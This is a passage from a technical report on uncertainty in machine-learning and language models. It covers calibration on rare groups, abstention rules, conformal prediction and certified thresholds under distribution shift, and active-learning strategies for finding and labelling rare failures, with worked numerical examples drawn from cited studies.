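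Part of the overconfidence seems to come from asking a model about its own answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in one group of wrong answers was near zero when the answers came from the user, but as high as 60% when they were the model's own. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can reduce calibration further.

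People can be better than models at judging how reliable their predictions are in their own fields. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of the results of scientific experiments and found that human experts' confidence rose with their accuracy, while models' confidence was poorly calibrated.

### Calibration within a rare group

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on a rare group, because errors on different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every case but is right on 91% of common cases and only 40% of a group that makes up 2% of the total. It is right about 90% of the time overall, but its confidence is 50 percentage points too high for the rare group. A group of that size can shift the overall gap between confidence and accuracy by at most 2 points, even if the model is always certain and always wrong about it.

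Checking the group separately takes many labels. To estimate an accuracy of about 40% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 370 cases from the group. With random sampling, the developer would have to label about 18,000 cases to find that many. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because it uses one T for all cases, and the common cases mostly determine its value.

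*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how language models' calibration on rare-disease cases changes with the rarity of the disease. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the ECE was 42% on the less rare diseases and 73% on the ultra-rare ones. The paper also scored each answer by the average log-probability the model gave to its words. The AUROC of this score fell from 0.79 to 0.36 on the ultra-rare diseases, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, and keeping only the high-scoring answers would have been worse than choosing at random.

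The same model's stated confidence still ranked its answers on ultra-rare diseases well, with an AUROC of 0.905. But the models in the study were right on at most 5% of these cases, so even in the tenth of cases where each model's stated confidence was highest, only 2–18% of answers were right.

### Familiar inputs whose answers have changed

All of these scores can miss errors caused by concept shift, a change in the relation between input and outcome. Suppose a bank starts to send genuine security warnings with wording that used to appear only in fraudulent emails. A spam filter trained on last year's mail might give such a warning a 97% probability of being spam. The members of an ensemble trained on the same mail would agree, and the email's features would lie close to those of past spam. The prediction would look safe on every score, even though the email is legitimate.

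The scores depend only on the input, the model and the old training data, so they are unaffected by a change in the relation between input and outcome. When p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not, the scores of incoming cases have exactly the same distribution as before, so no threshold can reveal the shift. Kang and colleagues explicitly assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so their finding that networks make more cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs offers no protection against this kind of shift.

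A language model has the same problem when someone asks who holds a political office just after an election. The question is still familiar, and the model may have seen the old answer thousands of times. An additional input, such as a current news report or the bank's verified address, can distinguish the new situation from the old one. Without such an input, a developer can discover the change only by collecting recent cases with their true outcomes.

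## When a model should abstain, and which guarantees survive a shift

A model can abstain when its uncertainty score passes a threshold, which means it passes the case to a person or a fallback instead of making a prediction. The developer has to choose the threshold, and the best choice depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. The developer may also want a guarantee, such as a limit on the error rate among the cases the model answers. Most such guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the threshold.

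### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs A, which is less than E. If the model's answer has a probability p of being wrong, answering costs pE on average, while abstaining always costs A. Answering is cheaper when pE is less than A, so the model should

answer if p < A ÷ E

If an error is ten times as bad as passing the case to a person, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%. This minimises the expected loss on each case, and therefore the total. The rule is named after Chow, who also derived the relation between its error rate and abstention rate in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

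The model can follow the rule without exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a cost ratio of 0.2. The model only has to determine whether either class has a probability above 80%, so a true probability of 88% leads to the same decision as 96%.

Some errors do more harm than others, so each answer needs its own threshold. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis has a loss of 20, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a doctor's review has a loss of 0.5. Answering "no sepsis" has a lower expected loss than a review when the probability of sepsis is below 2.5% (20 × 0.025 = 0.5), and answering "sepsis" has a lower expected loss than a review when the probability is above 50%. A doctor should review the cases in between.

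Developers often can't measure the harm of errors and abstentions in the same units. They might instead set a maximum error rate and maximize the number of answers, or set an answer rate and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The model answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, and may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

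All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. Class probabilities can reveal ambiguity, but a model can also assign a high probability to one class on a novel input, and under Chow's rule it would then answer.

### The trade-off between error and answer rate

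Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases. Its chance of error is 1% on 500 of them, 5% on 300, 20% on 150 and 50% on the last 50. The table shows the results as the developer lets the model answer harder cases, with a loss of 10 for each error and 1 for each abstention.

| Highest chance of error answered | Answer rate | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 550 |
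| 5% | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | 400 |
| 20% | 95% | 50 | 5.3% | 550 |
| 50% | 100% | 75 | 7.5% | 750 |

Chow's threshold here is 10%, and stopping below it does give the lowest cost.

A model can meet a target for the error rate among its answers and still have a high error rate on a rare and difficult group. With a target of 5%, for example, it could answer all of the 800 easier cases and 133 of the 150 that have a 20% chance of error, because the easier cases bring the average down.

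In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a model's trade-off between accuracy and answer rate with the best one possible. If a model is right on a share a of all cases and ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it can answer that share without errors. At higher answer rates, its accuracy is a divided by the answer rate. With a perfect ranking, the model in the table could answer 92.5% of cases without errors.

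Real models fall short of this for several reasons, including outcome noise, poor ranking and distribution shift. For example, if the 5% risk in the table is pure noise, no score could separate the 15 errors from the rest of those 300 cases. Rabanser and Papernot also show that temperature scaling does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes the ranking. Scores that reorder the cases, such as those from an ensemble, can help more.

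### Conformal prediction

A model that is unsure can also give several possible answers. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, and it works with any model. The most common version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Score how badly the model's prediction fits each true label. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
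3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 held-out cases and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 900th score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, and 10% and 5% for two other conditions, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

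The guarantee is that

probability that the set contains the true label ≥ 1 − α

This probability is usually called coverage, but papers on abstention use the same word for the answer rate. The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 900. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when no two scores are equal, which is 90.1% here. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, though a bad model needs larger sets to reach 90%.

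A developer could use these sets to make the model abstain unless the set contains a single label. But the guarantee covers all sets together, and the error rate among single-label sets can be higher. If half of the cases get a single label and all of the misses are among them, a 10% miss rate overall means 20% of the answers are wrong.

### Covering rare classes

The same averaging can leave a rare class with no protection. Suppose that one class makes up 1% of cases and the sets never contain it when it is the true label, while they cover 90.9% of the other cases:

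0.99 × 90.9% + 0.01 × 0% = 90.0%

The guarantee holds even though every set for the rare class is wrong. This is a realistic danger because a model tends to give low probabilities to labels that were rare in its training data.

The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each class from that class's held-out cases. A label enters the set if its score is within its own threshold, so nobody has to know the true class in advance. The sets then contain the true label for at least 90% of the cases in every class.

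The coverage guarantee from separate thresholds also holds under label shift, where the class frequencies change but the cases within each class still look the same. If the rare class in the example grew from 1% to 10% of cases, coverage with a single threshold would fall to 0.9 × 90.9%, or 82%. With a threshold for each class, it would stay at 90% or more, whatever the new frequencies.

This protection requires enough labelled held-out cases from each class. The position in step 3 can't exceed the number of those cases, so each class needs at least 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. If a class has fewer, its label has to go into every set. A developer labelling cases at random would need to label about 900 to find 9 from a 1% class. With only 9, the threshold would be the highest of their scores, so one odd example could put the label into almost every set. Finding 100 examples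 of that class would take about 10,000 labels.

The same method works for groups defined by the inputs, such as patients at one hospital, as long as someone has recorded the groups. It can't help with a subgroup that nobody has identified, such as the collapsed lungs without a chest drain. A developer can't avoid this problem by requiring 90% coverage for every possible input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for continuous inputs and with no assumptions about the data, the prediction intervals would have to be infinitely long on average.

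### Certifying the error rate among answers

A developer can directly test whether the error rate among answered cases stays within a target, which conformal sets don't guarantee. The developer lists possible thresholds from strict to lenient, then works down the list, using held-out labels to calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the cases the model would answer at each threshold. Testing stops at the first threshold whose bound is above the target, and the model uses the last one that passed. If none passes, the model abstains on every case. This procedure limits the risk of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the target, again assuming that new cases come from the same distribution.

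*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often there are enough labels for any threshold to pass. By the formula behind the rule of three, a model needs at least 29 labelled answers to certify an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, even if it gets all of them right. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 for an 80% chance of passing.

Certifying 50 groups separately takes 450 labelled answers per group, because the groups have to share the permitted 5% risk of a false certificate. The gap between the true error rate and the target affects the number of answers needed much more than sharing the risk does. With a true error rate of 9%, each group would need 13,407 labelled answers.

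The researchers then tried four systems, each with one fixed model. The table shows the share of cases each system could answer with a single certificate and with a separate certificate for each group.

| System | Groups | 80% precision: single / separate | 90% precision: single / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calling software tools | 4 | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Comment moderation | 5 | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
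| Skin-lesion classification | 7 | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommendation | 18 | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

Precision means the share of answers that are right, so 90% precision is a 10% error rate. The answer rate depends heavily on the model. The moderation model answered almost as often under the stricter target, while the recommender could answer almost nothing once each film genre had to be certified separately at 90% precision.

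Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed. In simulations that used every group's true error rate to plan the merges, the best merges raised the answer rate by an average of 15.7 percentage points over merges that only balanced the number of labels. With estimated error rates, the gain was only 0.5 points. Using half of the planning data to propose merges and the other half to choose among them gave a gain of 6.0 points. This was only 2.1 points more than random merges gained, and the median advantage over random merges was zero.

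Merging also brings back the averaging problem, because the certificate applies to the merged group and not to each of its members. To keep the groups meaningful, Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within the 18 topics of one dataset of user requests, which lowered the answer rate by 17 to 25 points.

### Certified thresholds on shifted data

No method can guarantee accuracy under every possible shift. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee requires either an assumption about the shift or a model that can abstain on some cases. The paper describes PQ learning, which uses labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones to aim for few errors on the new cases and few abstentions on the old ones, however different the two sets of inputs are. The method still requires the right label for a given input to stay the same, and it sets no limit on abstentions among the new cases,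 so the model may abstain on all of them if they are all unfamiliar.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on shifted data, using two small language models (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters) that choose from a list of options. They certified the thresholds for a 10% error rate, with 90% confidence, on familiar tasks and two other datasets. They then applied those thresholds to nine shifted datasets, which included new subjects, different class frequencies and altered lists of options. Three training runs of each model gave 27 tests.

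| Rule for answering | 0.6B: tests above 10% error | 0.6B: answer rate | 4B: tests above 10% error | 4B: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, certified | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Learned score, certified | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Conformal set with one label | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |

If the certificates had still held after the shifts, no more than about 2.7 of the 27 tests should have exceeded the target on average. The learned score came close to that limit. The researchers trained it to predict the model's errors from several measures of uncertainty and the number of options. They suggest that a single threshold on the highest class probability fails because a given probability means different things with 4 options and with 77. The conformal rule did badly for the reason given earlier. With it, the smaller model's error rate on the questions it answered averaged 24.5%.

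A stricter threshold helped a little. The researchers certified one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two extra datasets, then used whichever was stricter. With the learned score, this reduced failures from 5 to 3 for the smaller model and from 3 to 2 for the larger, but it lowered the answer rate by 3 to 4 points. The researchers came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

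No threshold could have prevented some of the failures. On two datasets with many options, the smaller model was wrong 30–60% of the time even on the 5% of answers it was most confident in. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong ones, the models using the learned score abstained in only 36% and 17% of cases.

### Weighting for covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can restore the conformal guarantee by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. The weight of an input is

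w(x) = new p(x) ÷ old p(x)

Tibshirani and colleagues replace the ordinary threshold in step 3 with a weighted one, in which each held-out score counts in proportion to its weight. The new case also gets a share of the total weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely bad. If that share is larger than α, the set must include every possible answer, which is close to abstaining. This can happen when a case is common now but was very rare before.

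The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases. When they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%. Using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%.

Usually nobody knows the correct weights, but a developer can estimate them from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, the input's weight is proportional to c ÷ (1 − c). In the same experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. The test was favourable because it had only five variables and resampling could not change the relation between input and outcome. Even so, one of the two classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of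 1 of being new, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities.

Weighting also makes the held-out data less informative. Suppose that 80 of 100 held-out emails are short and 20 are long, but 80% of new emails are long. The short emails get a weight of 0.25 and the long ones a weight of 4. A common formula for the effective sample size is

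(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 100² ÷ 325 ≈ 31

The 100 weighted emails now provide about as much information as 31 unweighted ones, so the actual coverage will vary more from one held-out sample to another. If the old data contained no long emails, weighting could not correct for their absence.

### Adaptive thresholds

When labels arrive soon after each prediction, the developer can adjust the threshold continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with the target miss rate as α and update it after every case:

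next α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here the miss term is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a γ of 0.005, each miss lowers α by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises α by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target under any kind of shift, including concept shift. The proof relies only on the fact that α can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so α has to rise again. With these settings,

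|miss rate over T cases − 10%| ≤ 181 ÷ T

That limit is loose at first. After 1,000 cases the miss rate could still be 18 percentage points from the target, and it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee a difference of no more than 1 point. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the sets vary more in size.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve companies' share prices. They chose four to present because a fixed threshold clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the failure came during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, the adaptive version kept coverage over two-year windows about as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. It also did well on the other eight.

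The guarantee holds only on average over time. A method could satisfy it by giving nine sets that contain every possible answer and then an empty one, or by always missing a class that makes up 1% of cases. The method also needs to learn the true answer to every case. With share prices, that answer is available the next day, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### Labelled audits

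A developer who can label a few hundred recent cases has another option. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), Zhou, Fathony and colleagues use part of such a sample to train a second model, the audit model, which predicts whether the original model will be right. They use the rest to calculate the conformal threshold.

Ordinary conformal prediction would already reach 90% coverage overall, because the labelled cases come from the new distribution. The audit model is meant to identify cases where the original model is unreliable, so that they get larger sets. One version of the method uses it to adjust the original model's probabilities. Another uses it to sort cases into groups by predicted reliability, and guarantees 90% coverage within each group.

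The researchers tested this on images of tissue that may contain tumours. They trained the original model at one hospital and drew 10% of the new cases from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on the images where the original model was unreliable. The audited versions covered these images better, with sets of about the same size. Retraining the original model on the new labels produced sets that were too large and no better matched to the difficulty of each image.

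The audit model also makes mistakes, which matter most for small groups. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage within a truly unreliable group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group) ÷ (the group's share of all cases)

If the group makes up 10% of cases and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the guarantee falls from 90% to 68%. If the group makes up only 2% of cases, no guarantee is left. The labels also have to come from the same distribution as the cases that follow, so another shift would require another audit.

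### Changed frequencies and changed answers

Priye and colleagues also tested their certificates under two kinds of shift, using models that sort customer requests by intent. The certificates guaranteed that at least 90% of answers would be right. The first test changed the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the known intents. When that share rose from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%, precision at the old threshold fell to 75.3%.

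This is a label shift, so reweighting can correct it. With the exact frequencies, reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the models answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, they answered 68.7%, and precision was 86.7%, still below the target. They answered more requests in the second case because the estimates led them to abstain less often than the new mix required.

In the second test, the researchers created a concept shift by keeping the requests the same and turning a fraction of the models' confident right answers into wrong ones. Since new p(x) equals old p(x), the weight w(x) is 1 for every request, so the weighted threshold is the same as the old one even with perfect estimates of the weights.

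New labels make it possible to detect this kind of change, but not to undo it. When 5% of the confident right answers became wrong, setting new thresholds with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, at an answer rate of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run, and the models abstained on everything. This is roughly what we should expect, because if one in ten confident answers is wrong regardless of its score, even the strictest threshold has an error rate of about 10%.

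A developer must also notice a shift before responding to it. Label shift is often easy to notice because it changes how often the model predicts each class. Saeed and colleagues compared class frequencies in windows of 50 predictions with the usual frequencies. They detected 95–99% of large changes, with false alarms in at most 5% of unshifted streams. Concept shift may leave the predictions unchanged, and Priye and colleagues tested a monitor for it that labelled 5% of requests. After 2,000 labelled requests, the monitor had detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. Collecting that many labels takes 40,000 requests, among which a shift of that size could cause as many as 1,000 additional errors.

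## Choosing which cases from deployment to label

New labels can reveal a shift and help a developer repair the model, but each label costs money, and rare cases take the most labels to find. If a kind of case occurs once in 1,000 inputs, finding 50 by labelling at random takes about 50,000 labels, give or take 7,000. If a filter can select inputs so that 20% of them are cases of that kind, finding 50 takes about 250 labels.

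The filter needs many unlabelled inputs, but those are usually easy to collect. If it catches 40% of the true cases, it has to process about 125,000 inputs to find 50. The greater problem is that nobody will label the 60% it misses, which probably differ from the ones it catches. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes this problem at a company that checked web pages for advertisers. Some kinds of objectionable page occurred only once in every 10,000 to 10 million pages. Filtering for selected phrases made them much easier to find, but skewed the data heavily towards pages that used those phrases.

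Active learning is a more flexible alternative. It selects the cases whose labels are expected to help most, and updates the selection as labels arrive.

### Three selection rules

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases that the current model finds hardest to classify. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set it out as a loop:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
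2. Use it to estimate the probability that each unlabelled case belongs to the class.
3. Have a person label the few cases with probabilities closest to 50%.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels so far, and return to step 2.

They tested it on 319,463 news headlines and ten topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three headlines on the topic and added four labels per round, up to 999 in total. For most topics, this produced a classifier as good as one trained on 100,000 or more random headlines, and the largest reduction in labels was about 500-fold. That figure probably overstates the method's benefit. On six of the ten topics, 999 selected headlines gave better results than all 319,463 did, so the training procedure must have made poor use of large datasets. When the three starting headlines were not typical of the topic, the method took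 much longer to find more examples.

Uncertainty sampling can select a case whose predicted probability is near 50% only because the outcome is noisy, and the model then learns little from the label. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed selecting the case whose label should reveal the most about the model's parameters. Their method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), scores each case by the disagreement term from the entropy split used for ensembles, calculated across plausible settings of the parameters.

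Calculating the expected information directly requires updating the model once for each possible label of each candidate. With 10,000 candidates and 10 possible labels, that is 100,000 updates to choose one case. The disagreement term gives the same answer using only the current model's predictions.

Both rules can waste labels when a developer selects many cases at once. The 1,000 most uncertain images, for example, may include hundreds that look alike. Developers usually select cases in batches for neural networks, because retraining after every label would take too long. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead spread the labels over the input space, an approach called core-set selection. In its simplest version, the algorithm finds the unlabelled case farthest from its nearest labelled case, adds it to the list for labelling, and repeats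 until the budget runs out.

For example, suppose cases lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10, and only the one at 0 has a label. The algorithm first selects 10, which is 10 units from the nearest label. It then selects 6, which is 4 units from the nearest label, and every remaining case is now within 2 units of one. With this simple version, the largest distance from any case to its nearest label is at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of labels.

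Sener and Savarese measured distance using a network's features. They proved that, if the network fits its labelled examples perfectly and similar inputs have similar outcomes, the largest distance from any case to its nearest labelled one limits the average loss over the pool. Their method chooses cases to reduce that distance, so an isolated oddity can take a label that would have been more useful elsewhere. To limit this, the full version allows 1 in 10,000 cases to go uncovered. A developer looking for rare cases would need to be careful with that allowance, because it could leave out the ones that matter.

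### Cases the model is confidently wrong about

Uncertainty sampling and BALD both choose cases using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about a rare kind of case, neither rule will select it. Suppose a hate-speech classifier gives pages that use a new code word a 3% probability of being hate speech. Thousands of ordinary pages will have probabilities closer to 50%, and more arrive every week, so the pages with the code word may never reach the front of the queue. The model then gets no labels that could correct the error, and its predictions for those pages stay just as confident.

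Attenberg and Provost observed something like this in a collection of newsgroup posts, in which about 1 post in 80 was about science. Uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly at first, then made almost no progress over many rounds. To find out why, the researchers ranked all the posts by predicted probability after each round and tracked the science posts. Groups of science posts were scattered throughout the ranking, including among posts the classifier was confident were about something else, and their positions hardly changed. Progress resumed only after uncertainty sampling had run out of posts the classifier was less certain about. Some science posts were still unaffected at the end, even though the model's AUROC was very good by then.

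The researchers also tried a committee of models, with extra weight on cases that might belong to the rare class. It mostly stalled in the same way, because all the models were trained on the same labeled cases, which left out much of that class.

Core-set selection can find some of these cases because it doesn't use the model's confidence. But it depends on the model's features, which may not separate the rare case from common ones. In the network that represented dogs and cats almost identically, for instance, the dogs would be too close to labeled cats for the algorithm to prioritize them.

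### Directed search by people

A person who knows what hate speech looks like can find examples with a search engine, whatever the model predicts. Attenberg and Provost compared this kind of search with active learning on six collections of web pages and newsgroup posts, in which the rare class made up between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 items. Search produced much better classifiers from the same number of examples. They also varied how rare the class was in one collection. At 1 in 10,000, neither uncertainty sampling nor random labelling could reliably find even one example of it in 10,000 labels.

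Searching for an example usually costs more than labelling one. On the newsgroup posts, search was better value until each example it found cost about eight times as much as a label. In the researchers' commercial work, finding several hundred objectionable pages cost only about twice as much per page as ordinary labelling. At that price, finding 30 examples costs the same as 60 labels, while finding 30 examples of a 1-in-1,000 case by labelling at random would take about 30,000 labels.

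The comparison favoured search because the researchers simulated it by drawing at random from examples whose labels they already knew. The simulated searchers therefore found every variety of the rare class in proportion to its frequency, whereas real searchers find the varieties that they can think of and that their search engine ranks highly. Examples from the web may also differ from the inputs a deployed model receives, which would introduce another distribution shift. Attenberg and Provost suggest directing searchers away from examples the model already recognises.

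The researchers also combined search with active learning, switching from search to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought little improvement. When search cost eight times as much as a label, this combination reached a high AUROC at a much lower cost than either method alone. Search found examples of the main varieties of the rare class, and uncertainty sampling then refined the model's decision boundary.

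### Similarity search from known examples

Sometimes the first example of a failure comes from a complaint. One advertiser told Attenberg and Provost's company that her advertisement had appeared on a set of unsuitable pages, and those pages became training data. A developer with even one such example can look for others with similar features, have the closest ones labelled, and repeat the search around each newly confirmed failure.

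Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*. For each rare concept, they started with five known examples and 95 random images without the concept. They took features from a network that had never been trained on the concepts. In each round, their algorithm considered only the 100 nearest neighbours of each image labelled so far and chose 100 of these candidates to label.

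On ImageNet, each of 450 concepts appeared in 0.1–0.2% of about 640,000 images. With 2,000 labels per concept, selecting the candidates most likely to show the concept found 74% of its images on average. For a concept with 1,300 images, that would be about 960 images, while labeling 2,000 randomly chosen images would find about 4.

However, finding more examples did not improve the final classifier. The table compares selection rules after 2,000 labels. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images of the concept above the rest, and a perfect score is 1.

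| Selection among the neighbours | Share of the concept's images found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to show the concept | 74% | 0.692 |
| Most uncertain | 57% | 0.695 |

A classifier trained on labels for every image scored 0.699, and one trained on random labels scored 0.436. A developer who wants to remove harmful images should therefore select the images most likely to be harmful, but either rule is adequate for training a classifier.

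The main benefit of looking only at neighbours was speed. The same selection rules found nearly the same number of images when they scanned the whole collection. With 10 billion images, the neighbour search took seconds per round on one machine, while scanning everything took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores. Being near a known example wasn't enough by itself. Choosing at random from the neighbours, rather than from the whole collection, raised the share of images found by less than 1 percentage point.

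The approach works best when examples of a concept lie close together. On OpenImages, a collection with rarer and more scattered concepts, it found only about 35% of the examples with 2,000 labels. It did much better on compact concepts such as "monster truck" than on loose ones such as "electric blue". If a rare failure comes in several unrelated forms, a search that starts from one of them may never reach the others.

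### A reserved share of random labels

Developers can use directed search only for failures they have imagined, and similarity search only for failures they have already seen. Labeling random cases can reveal other failures, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for it. If a developer labels 200 random cases a week, a failure that affects 1 case in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in the first week and a 95% chance of appearing within 15 weeks. Once it appears, the developer can use similarity search to find more examples while labeling far fewer cases.

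For a failure that affects 1 case in 100,000, the same schedule would take about 29 years to reach a 95% chance of labeling at least one such case. Labeling randomly chosen cases is therefore a realistic way to protect against uncommon unknown failures, but not extremely rare ones.

### When random choice does as well

Random labelling is also the baseline for any selection rule, and the rules often fail to beat it. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. The tests covered uncertainty sampling, BALD, core-set selection and several variants, with five models and four datasets. Apart from one slight gain, none of the methods did better than random choice, and some did worse.

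To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the labels and recorded its confidence in the right answer to each question during training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. The researchers examined a random sample of these and found a few groups, including questions that required reading text in the picture, questions that needed outside knowledge, and questions with several reasonable answers. They called these groups collective outliers. The selection methods spent much of their early budget on these questions, which the models could not learn to answer.

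BALD ought to avoid questions with several reasonable answers, because the uncertainty about them is mostly outcome noise. It failed partly because its score assumes that the model can learn from the label. A model that cannot read text may give inconsistent answers about a sign. This inconsistency looks like model uncertainty, but it may persist however many signs people label.

When the researchers removed half of the pool, mainly outliers, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but removing them isn't a practical remedy, because identifying them required labels for the whole pool. The tests on one of the large datasets also left little room for any method to succeed, because going from half of the labels to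 all of them improved accuracy by only 2%.

Other experiments show how much the results depend on the data and the starting point.

| Experiment | Cases | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Gale | Rare news topics, starting from 3 examples | Uncertainty sampling much better |
| Coleman and colleagues | Rare image concepts, starting from 5 examples | Uncertainty sampling much better, core-set no better |
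| Sener and Savarese | Common objects and digits, labelled in large batches | Uncertainty sampling worse, core-set better |
| Karamcheti and colleagues | Questions about pictures | Almost no gain from any method |

Uncertainty sampling did well where the class was rare and the model already had some examples of it. Random choice is easy to beat in those conditions because nearly all its labels go to irrelevant cases. Uncertainty sampling did badly in large batches, which Sener and Savarese attribute to selecting many similar images. Even a version that used each image's true loss did worse than random choice. Core-set selection showed the opposite pattern because it spreads labels over the whole pool. This helps when every class is common but leaves few labels for a concept that appears in 0.1% of images.

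These experiments date from 1994 to 2021, and newer models will change some of the results. Current models can read text in pictures, so many of the questions that were outliers in 2021 would now be learnable. But the failure isn't specific to older models, because any model will be uncertain about some cases that more labels can't help it learn. Before relying on a selection rule, a developer can check for this by spending part of the labeling budget on randomly chosen cases, then comparing a model trained on those with one trained on the rule's selections, using a separate random test set.

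### Why selected labels give a biased error rate

Labels chosen to improve a model can't be used directly to estimate how often it is wrong. If they are for cases the model is uncertain about, those cases are harder than average, so the error rate among them is higher than the model's overall rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) add in *Active Testing* that the overestimate is larger for overconfident models, so it can also distort a comparison between two models.

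Weighting each label by the inverse of its case's chance of selection corrects for labeling some kinds of case more heavily than others. Suppose a model has handled 1,000 cases. It was confident about 900 and got 18 of them (2%) wrong, and it was uncertain about the other 100 and got 40 of them (40%) wrong. The true error rate is therefore 5.8%. A developer who doesn't know this rate labels 50 random cases from each group and finds the expected number of errors, which is 1 among the confident cases and 20 among the uncertain ones. Each confident case had a 1 in 18 chance of selection and each uncertain case a 1 in 2 chance, so the errors are weighted by 18 and 2. The weighted total is 58 errors in 1,000 cases, which matches the true rate.

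| Group | Cases | Labels | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 900 | 50 | 1/18 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 21%. With them, it is (18 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 5.8%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, slightly lower than the 2.2 points from labeling 100 cases chosen entirely at random.

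The correction works only if every case has some chance of being selected. If the developer had labelled only uncertain cases, as in uncertainty sampling, no weight could have accounted for the 18 errors among the confident ones, and the estimate would have been 4.0%. Using a filter to collect test data causes the same problem, because the cases the filter misses will also be missing from the test.

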